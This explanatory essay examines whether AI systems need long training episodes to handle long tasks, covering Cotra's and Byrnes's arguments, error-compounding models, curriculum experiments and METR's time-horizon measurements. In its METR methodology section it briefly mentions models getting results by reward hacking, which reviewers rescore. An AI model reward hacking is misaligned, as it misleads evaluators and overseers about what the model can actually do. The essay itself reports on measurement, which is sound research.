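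If Byrnes is right, longer training episodes wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer would still freeze the parameters afterwards, leaving the model only its context to learn with. The model would need *continual learning*, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. In practice this probably means an algorithm that keeps adjusting the parameters while the model is in use. So Byrnes's argument supports Cotra's doubts about short training but not the conclusion that developers need year-long episodes.

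**Whether evolution's timescale carries over.** Cotra's evidence is that many animals learn things their ancestors never encountered, such as dogs that learn over months to guide blind people. Evolution presumably shaped this ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years.

Natural selection works only through survival and reproduction, so it can't compare two puppies after a week of lessons and breed from the quicker one. A developer, however, can give two models the same unfamiliar ten-minute game and keep the better learner. Evolution's slow feedback therefore shows that long horizons were enough, but showing that they are necessary requires a further assumption, that how well a model learns in ten minutes is a poor predictor of how well it learns over a year. Most arguments that long training can be avoided give reasons to doubt assumptions of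 this kind.

### How short training could be enough

**Human judgement can stand in for distant results.** Small children brush their teeth for their parents' approval, which comes at once, though the benefit comes years later. In the same way, an overseer who knows what tends to work can reward a model today for results expected next year. A developer can stretch a small number of such judgements by training a *reward model* to predict them and letting it score a much larger number of attempts. This saves most when recognising good work takes far fewer parameters than doing it. Imitation offers a similar shortcut, since a model that copies an expert's decisions also copies habits that the expert took years to form. (Some researchers also prefer judgement as a reward for safety reasons.)

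The weak point is that somebody must already know what works. Parents know about tooth decay because earlier generations saw it happen. Nobody has comparable knowledge about an untried research programme, and a model trained on an overseer's guesses will learn the mistakes in them as well as the insights.

**A model can chain short reasoning steps and then learn from the result.** Someone deciding whether to sell a company might reason in short steps that it would need many more users to be worth much, so it isn't worth much, so the offer is good. A developer can train a model on such steps, run many of them to reach a decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. The improved model then produces better steps for the next round. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way. Its network suggested promising moves, a search explored the positions that followed, and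 the network learned to imitate the moves the search favoured.

Board games suit this method because the rules determine exactly what follows from a move and who has won. Business decisions can't be checked this way, and errors add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only about 37% of the time. The method also requires that people or models can break the reasoning into steps, which may not be possible for an experienced manager's sense that a deal is wrong.

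**Some strategies work at any length.** The method of adding two numbers column by column, carrying as needed, works for three digits or three hundred. Cotra thought a large enough model trained on problems of increasing size would probably learn such rules, because they are the most natural way to do well at every size, and could then solve far larger problems. Human planning may be similar. People work towards outcomes more than a generation away, although evolution had little opportunity to select for that directly.

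However, a model that memorised every two-digit sum would do just as well on two-digit problems and fail on three-digit ones. High scores on short tasks therefore don't show which strategy a model has learned, so experiments have to test the model on longer tasks. It is also unclear how much of running a company resembles column addition. Keeping a list of unfinished work probably helps with tasks of any length, but there may be no short task that lets a model practise judging which market will exist in five years.

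**Long-range skills may be simple enough to need few examples.** Cotra imagines a robot with a complicated body that gets a reward of 1 if it walks left for 10,000 steps and nothing otherwise. Learning to walk is hard, but the feedback comes quickly. Learning to keep going left takes 10,000 steps per example, but there is very little to learn. With N short examples and M long ones, the average horizon is

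(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

If N is a million, the average is about 1.1 steps when M is 10 and about 11 steps when M is 1,000. OpenAI's Dota 2 system, which won largely through fast combat, may be a real example of this. Cotra also took the small size of the human genome as a hint that there is relatively little to learn over horizons of years.

But a skill that is simple to state can be hard to find. A robot that kept changing direction at random would almost never complete 10,000 steps to the left, so it would have few if any successes to learn from. Some long-range skills may be complicated as well as slow to carry out. In a war or a market, opponents adapt, so a fixed rule like "keep going left" stops working.

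**Many long jobs consist of short tasks.** A venture capitalist's work is partly deciding, one company at a time, whether to invest. Doctors, lawyers and IT support staff also handle many cases that they can start without prior context and finish within hours or days. Some other long tasks require action only briefly at the start. For example, a model might design an investment portfolio in an hour, and a simulation of the next ten years could then produce the reward. The simulation would probably cost much less than running the model for ten years.

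Software offers the clearest recent example. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* looked at large programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its author expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems would have a time horizon on these jobs of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy suspected that the jobs are shorter than they seem. In a search for security flaws, for example, many people can look in different places and then follow the most promising leads. If a job can be divided this way, its true horizon may be a few days or a week.

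Splitting a long task into short ones works badly when the pieces depend on one another. An investor can judge each company separately, for example, but still has to maintain relationships with founders for years, and a promise to one founder limits what the investor can do later.

Cotra expected developers to combine these methods. They might choose work that naturally takes hours or days, rely on most skills from five-minute tasks carrying over to it, and use a small number of day-long examples or human judgements for the rest. Cotra thought this more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020, because it would require a lot of infrastructure and know-how.

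### Estimating what pretraining saves

Pretraining might also reduce the number of long examples a model needs. In the comments on Cotra's report, one reader tried to calculate the reduction for a target task whose horizon is ten million times as long as the pretraining task's. If a pretraining example lasts one second, a target example lasts about four months.

The reader used a formula fitted to models that had trained on ordinary text before they trained on computer code:

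D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_F is the number of target-task examples the model trains on, N is its number of parameters, and D_T is the number of additional examples that pretraining is equivalent to. Suppose the task requires 1e13 examples in all and a model with 3e14 parameters. Let M be the compute needed to train that model from scratch on a short-horizon version of the task. Training it from scratch on the long-horizon version then takes 1e7 × M.

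The idea is to build a model c times larger and pretrain it cheaply, since larger models transfer more.

- Pretraining costs M × c^1.8, because each example costs c times as much and the model needs c^0.8 times as many.
- For pretraining to replace nearly all the long examples, the formula requires D_F to be about 7.74e17 × c^−2.1.
- The reader put the cost of training on those long examples at M × 7.74e11 × c^−2.1.

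The total is smallest, about 6e5 × M, when c is about 1,160. That is one-sixteenth of the total for training from scratch. The number of long examples falls from 1e13 to about 2.8e11.

But the last step overlooks that a model c times larger also takes c times as much compute to run on each *long* example, so the third term should be M × 7.74e11 × c^−1.1. The best large model then has c at about 10,000 and needs about 4e7 × M in compute, four times as much as training from scratch. It would be better to keep the model at its original size, and by the formula, pretraining would then be equivalent to only about 13% of the examples needed.

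The calculation rests on a doubtful assumption, so it doesn't show that pretraining is nearly useless for long tasks. The reader called it very questionable that constants measured for text and code would also hold for a transformative task, and the result is extremely sensitive to those constants. D_F appears in the formula only to the power of 0.18, so making the coefficient of 19,000 ten times larger cuts the number of long examples needed about 360,000-fold for a given model size. The corrected calculation would then give a saving of about 600-fold. A tenfold error in one constant is therefore enough to change whether pretraining solves most of the problem or hardly any of it.

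### A finite list of missing skills

Another argument for optimism is based on the tasks finished models fail at. If a system can do day-long tasks but not ten-day ones, it must lack some skill that matters for the longer tasks and hardly matters for the shorter ones. One forecaster, responding to METR's 2025 paper, argued that there can only be so many such skills. Working for an hour probably takes many skills that working for six minutes doesn't, such as recovering from a mistake, but working for ten days takes few that working for one day doesn't. If AI systems pick up the missing skills at a steady rate, their time horizons should grow faster and faster, and at some point task length should stop mattering much.

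Others in that discussion questioned whether long tasks depend on separate skills that a system either has or lacks. Keeping track of a plan, for instance, may improve gradually, with each improvement allowing somewhat longer tasks and no final skill left to learn. The steady rate of learning is also an assumption. Skills for longer tasks may take more time to learn, because each example is longer and examples are scarcer. One reply suggested that people are limited by how many layers of abstraction they can stack. Some students stop at algebra and others at quantum field theory, and more study helps each of them less and less. If AI systems have a similar limit, even a system with every ordinary working habit might be unable to complete a project that keeps requiring new abstractions.

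In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Scholl (2025) disputes that a task's length measures its difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Even within software, tasks range from making a web page to inventing the transformer. Scholl doubts that progress on everyday tasks says much about when AI will invent new methods, and compares forecasting one from the other to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records. METR's tasks also have exact solutions that can be checked automatically. Developers can train most easily on such tasks, so scores on them may overstate what AI can do elsewhere.

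Defenders answered that METR's trend is an observed regularity and doesn't depend on a theory of difficulty. It looked similar on messier tasks, and follow-up work found exponential growth in other fields too, though at different rates. A more sceptical commenter accepted this as modest evidence about the *rate* of progress but thought it was almost no evidence of how well current systems would do at inventing new science.

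Scholl's point that none of METR's tasks required a model to think novel thoughts now carries less weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, so models that do well on ordinary checkable tasks can also produce new mathematics. But Scholl had already named famous mathematical problems as an exception to the rule that checkable problems tend to be easy. A conjecture comes with an exact standard of success, whereas nobody had stated the problem that information theory would solve when Shannon began. A model could therefore have every skill on the forecaster's list and still be unable to identify which question to ask.

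### One system or many

The meta-learning argument is about a single model that transforms the economy on its own. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra describes transformative AI more broadly, as "a software program or set of software programs". Companies already do work that no employee could do alone, and they keep much of their long-term memory in files, procedures and contracts. Many models that each work for an hour might do the same if people or software divided up the work and passed on the results.

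How well many short tasks can substitute for one long task depends on the work. A hundred and sixty people working for a year are not equivalent to one person working for 160 years. They can test far more drug candidates, but they also have to explain things to each other and wait for one another's results. Adding programmers to a late project can delay it further. Copies of a model can skip some of the explaining, since a developer can start a thousand of them with the same notes, but they still have to wait when one step needs the result of another.

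Leaving the long-range planning to people limits how much AI can speed up the work. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. This is close to why Cotra originally wanted a model that could learn a research field with very little help. Software that organises the jobs removes that limit, but then the software and its models have to detect when a plan has failed and choose what to try next.

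Byrnes's objection applies even to a very well-organised group. Byrnes imagines a data centre full of geniuses, sealed off for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would come out with whole new fields of science. Byrnes doubts that language models with fixed parameters could do the same, however many there were and however long their notes, because each model would have to understand the new field from the notes alone. Byrnes allows that the models might match the humans over one minute. The respondent in that debate thought the gap might not matter much for AI research in the next few years, because the field still has many promising ideas that require hardly any new concepts.

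## Experiments on extending short skills to long tasks

A model can have every skill a long task requires and still fail through one mistake along the way. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. At 99% per step the odds are even at about 69 steps, and at 99.9% at about 693. In general, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

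n = ln(s) / ln(p)

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles this number. A model with even odds of completing 100 steps has an accuracy of 99.31% per step. To have the same odds over 200 steps, it needs 99.65%, and over 400 steps, 99.83%. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to be slowing to a stop. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument against judging AI progress by short tests.

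The formula assumes that a step is equally hard wherever it comes in a task, and that a model never repairs a mistake. If these assumptions were true, short training would be enough for tasks of any length that consist of familiar steps, because a developer would only have to keep improving the model's accuracy on each step.

### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a person would need for the task. Its success rate then decays exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply work twice as long to finish a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through the first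 day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days'.

The model has one free parameter per agent, so its predictions are easy to check. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system METR had tested at the time, the 80% horizon was 0.25 times the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

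Later models fit less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, repeats METR's original figures for o3 and GPT-5. METR published its first pair of figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 19 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 | 30 minutes |
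| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 0.07 | 4.7 hours |

The individual ratios are uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised GPT-5's 50% horizon to 214 minutes after a change of tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ratios also depend on the fitting method. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) refitted METR's original data and got a steeper curve for GPT-5, which implies a ratio of about 0.29, not far from Ord's prediction. On METR's newer set of tasks, however, Zhao's curves imply a ratio of a quarter or less for nine of the ten strongest models. A constant failure rate also fits badly with the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. An agent with a half-life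 of one hour should succeed on 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute ones.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of succeeding on a task of length t is

exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the overall scale and k sets how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

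With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of it. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about six seconds, compared with nearly two minutes if the failure rate were constant. These estimates are very uncertain. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

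The figure for people had puzzled Ord from the start. Their success rate was about 50% on 1.5-hour tasks and above 20% on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%. Ord's 2025 essay gives 6.25%, but it halves the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it. Perhaps people are better at fixing their mistakes, or perhaps the data mix strong and weak workers, and the strong ones account for most successes on long tasks.

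### Safer with time, or just easier tasks?

Zhao shows that differences in task difficulty undermine the idea that an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. If half the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, success drops from nearly 100% on the shortest tasks to 74% on 10-minute ones, but only from 47% to 44% between one hour and two. The curve flattens even though the failure rate within each task is constant. At one hour the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks, so most of the further decline comes from the easy ones, where failures are rarer. METR's curve can't distinguish this from a real decline in the failure rate, however precisely METR measures it.

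Repeated attempts at the same task suggest that differences between tasks matter a great deal. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its horizon of a little over two hours doesn't mean it has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Zhao used repeated attempts to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. No reliable analysis showed a decline, and for some of the strongest models the rate seemed to rise.

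That estimate also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Researchers can't test this with METR's data because each task has only one length.

### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested it on an artificial task in which the model gets a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step one, so any difference in accuracy on the first 24 steps must come from the later steps.

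Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that reasons before it answers, attempted 100 such problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. In a second experiment, the extra errors were concentrated near the halfway point. Among attempts that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% went wrong in steps 19 to 24 when the problem ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued. Zhao also compared 48 steps with 96 using OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the problem continued to step 96.

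Longer problems differ from shorter ones in several ways, so Zhao varied these separately. The longer lists in the prompt caused nearly all the harm for Qwen3-8B, although they added only 144 tokens, and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b. The model also has to find its place in a longer list and writes more reasoning as it does so. The experiment couldn't separate the effects of these two causes.

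When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value at step 24 and posed the second half as a fresh problem, the model's error rate fell back to the level of a short task. This supports splitting long work into short pieces, as long as something verifies the result at each handover. It also means that a model's accuracy per step isn't fixed, so a developer can't measure it on short tasks and put it into the formula. Zhao tested two small models on one kind of arithmetic, so it is unclear how far this holds for larger models and real work.

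### Execution without planning

Long tasks usually require a model to decide what to do as well as to do it. Sinha and colleagues designed a long task that left the model nothing to decide. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. It needed no plan or outside knowledge, only the ability to keep repeating these steps.

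The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

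Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, even though knowing more didn't help with this task and the smaller models could already do a single turn. One explanation is that a larger network computes the same thing in several ways, so errors cancel out. But taking a majority vote over many answers from one model didn't produce a similar gain.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to an already wrong total. The growing length of the conversation or the model's own earlier mistakes might have caused the drop. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

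Both causes mattered. With a flawless history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But the more errors the researchers planted in the history, the worse all the models did, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They suspect it comes from pretraining, because a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

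Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when the earlier answers were right. Reinforcement learning may have made them aim for a correct answer more than a likely continuation. A more mundane explanation is that they worked out each turn afresh, without looking back at their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that don't reason, which suggests that this explanation is at least partly right. Telling those models to check their work helped less.

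Reasoning also extended what a model could do in a single turn. The researchers gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If a single mistake ruins the sum, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. Because the order of the additions doesn't matter, a model could add up parts of the list separately, so a task in which each step requires the previous result would be a harder test.

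These experiments compared finished models, so they don't show which training produced the longer runs. But a general habit of reasoning before answering made a large difference, which makes it less plausible that a model needs training on thousand-step tasks to carry out a thousand steps.

### Training on chains of school problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, tested directly whether training on tasks of one length improves performance on tasks of another. They took GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and linked the problems so that each answer supplied a number for the next. In one example, a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes sets the price of a wallet. The amount still needed to buy the wallet becomes the number of pages in a letter, and the final question is how many pages the writer produces in a year. The model received a reward only if this last answer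 was right.

The model was Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, with about 3 billion parameters. The curriculum began with single problems and moved to chains of two, three, four and then five problems, with 200 training steps at each length. For comparison, the researchers used the same amount of compute to train on single problems only, on chains of five only, or on a random mix of all five lengths. They also tested a model trained on single problems for just 200 steps.

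| Training | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links | 6 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems, 200 steps | 83.2% | 39.4% | 18.4% | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Single problems, equal compute | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Five-link chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Random mix | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
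| Curriculum up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Single-problem training barely helped with chains, which counts against the simplest hope for short training, that better steps are enough. The formula already overestimates the untrained model's accuracy on chains. At 82.8% per problem, it predicts 68.5% on two-problem chains, nearly twice the actual rate. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require skills of their own, such as keeping track of intermediate results, which single problems don't teach. Linking also changes the numbers in the later problems, and awkward numbers can make a problem harder than the original, which may explain part of the gap.

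Training only on five-link chains raised accuracy at two links but lowered it at four and five, probably because the model had too few successes to learn from. The untrained model solved fewer than 4% of five-link chains, so almost all its attempts earned no reward. Motwani and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that the useful signal in a batch of attempts grows with the number of attempts times the success rate. If each link succeeds half the time, a ten-link chain succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and every extra link doubles the number of attempts needed. A curriculum adds one link at a time to a chain that the model has nearly mastered, so the batch only has to grow in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that the model doesn't forget the earlier links.

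A lack of rewards doesn't explain the random mix's poor result as easily. The mix included plenty of single problems and short chains that the model could already solve, yet accuracy on two-link chains fell to about a third of its starting value. Something else probably went wrong in that run, so it is weak evidence that mixing lengths is a bad idea in general. The evidence that the curriculum helps is stronger, because two other models also improved, one with 7 billion parameters and one from a different developer.

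The curriculum also improved accuracy on chains longer than any in training. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 15.6% at four links for a model trained on up to three, and from 3.6% to 9.2% at five links for one trained on up to four. After the full curriculum, accuracy at eight links was 2.2%, up from zero. But most of this improvement could come from models getting the familiar part of the chain right more often. The model trained on up to four links became 2.7 times as accurate at four links and 2.6 times as accurate at five. If it had also become much better at adding an unfamiliar fifth link, the gain at five should have been clearly larger than the gain at four.

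Reinforcement learning sometimes only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find with enough tries. To check whether that had happened here, the researchers gave the models up to 128 attempts at each chain of six to eight links. The curriculum-trained model still solved many more chains than the original model, while training on single problems made little difference.

Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of problem. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for secondary-school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after single-problem training. On a set of logic puzzles it rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas single-problem training lowered it to 12.4%. Scores on two tests of handling long texts rose by about three percentage points each, and scores on geometry fell slightly. The model seems to have learned something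 more general than chained sums, though it still got about nine in ten competition problems wrong.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of training examples of each length. A moderate shift towards short chains produced a model about as accurate as an even split did, but took more computation. Developers with few long tasks can therefore partly make up for the shortage by training more on short ones, at least over this small range of lengths.

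### Skills that predict longer work

Developers might save even more if they knew which short skills long tasks depend on. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues proposed three candidates: persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They built simple, program-generated tests of these skills and compared models' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems.

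A simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the tests took about ten steps but correlated strongly with many tests that took hundreds. Predictions of SWE-bench scores were correct but had large error bars.

This correlation is useful for forecasting how a model will do on longer work without running the long tasks, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of training. Newer and larger models tend to be better at nearly everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if neither skill contributes to the other. To show that adaptability produces long-task ability, someone would have to train a model on the short test and see whether its software work improved. The school-maths experiment suggests that such an improvement can't be assumed, because training on single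 problems hardly helped with chained ones, even though the first skill is an obvious precursor of the second.

### From chains to open-ended work

A chain has a fixed number of steps and one correct route, and in these experiments nearly any uncorrected mistake made the final answer wrong. In much real work, mistakes are easier to fix. A programmer who breaks something often sees an error message within a minute and repairs it. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage. The task length at which it has even odds of success then rises from 69 steps to 693, the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes. The scores in these studies don't measure how well a model recovers from mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues name as a limitation.

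Tools also matter. A model that can run code needs only a short program to add up a million numbers, so its failure to do this unaided is weak evidence about what it could accomplish at work. But a program helps only when someone can state the step exactly, and the model still has to choose the right program and use it reliably.

In other respects, chains are far too easy. The prompt lists every step in order, and a script can check the result. Someone developing a product has to decide what to do next, notice when the plan no longer makes sense, and judge whether the work is any good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

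Motwani and colleagues also tested a much smaller increase in length than going from one-hour tasks to a month of full-time work, which would be more than a hundredfold. Their longest chain had eight links, 1.6 times as many as the longest in training, and accuracy on it was already down to about 2%.

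## Results of frontier models on long tasks

The software tasks that commercial models can complete half the time have become about 200 times longer in less than three years. For the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, these were tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they were tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Both figures are METR time horizons, and how much we can learn from them about long work depends on how METR estimates them.

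### Timing people, then testing models

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalyzed METR's data, report that METR typically collects about four attempts per task. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks, it has no usable measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead.

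METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who start without any background on it. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

A model then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on tokens and time. A script scores the attempts, and reviewers rescore any in which the model got its result by reward hacking. METR fits a curve to the scores:

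log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, α reflects how able the model is, and β is how fast its odds fall as tasks get longer. At even odds the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With invented values of 4.14 for α and 0.6 for β, this horizon is about two hours. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds by 45%, so the model succeeds on about 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, where the odds are four to one, is 24 minutes.

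Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon isn't measured separately. METR points out that, as a result, a model that gets better at tasks it seldom completes can end up with a *shorter* 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% sooner. This may account for part of the wide gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons.

### How fast horizons double

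The first five rows below come from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. Cotra gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
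| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On the new tasks, the long-run doubling time was unchanged at 196 days, but recent progress looked faster. The doubling time from 2023 on was 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks, and from 2024 on it was 89 days, compared with 109. Doubling every 131 days means roughly sevenfold growth in a year, and doubling every 89 days means roughly seventeenfold growth.

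Most of this change came from the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their spread of difficulty. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimated the new pace at tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

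Even forecasters who knew the trend well expected slower progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was about 15 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, half her median guess.

By May 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a new round of METR's tests. The new tests include far longer tasks than any in the earlier set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology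 Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially.

If a model had a time horizon of 16 hours in May 2026, a working year of about 2,000 hours would be seven doublings away. Models would reach it in early 2028 if the time horizon doubled every 89 days, in late 2028 at 131 days per doubling, and in early 2030 at 196 days. But the past data can't show which pace will hold, or whether growth will stay exponential. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's results. All four matched the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

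### Uncertain lengths and a steadier pace

The longest tasks matter most for judging the newest models, but METR knows least about them. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the other times are estimates. With so few tasks, one surprising success can change a model's estimated time horizon by hours.

Choices in the analysis also matter more for recent models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. It probably explains most of the difference between METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, 14.5 hours, and the 12 hours in the table.

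METR also treats each human time as exactly known, although it may be based on only a couple of attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a person giving up after ten hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

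Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling. So a forecast based on the trend can still be roughly right despite large errors in the human times, as long as those times are off by about the same factor for short and long tasks.

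METR's stronger contractors might have taken on the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than a typical professional would need. A task listed at eight hours might take one sixteen, and a model that masters it would have gained one more doubling than METR reported. The true trend would then be faster than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

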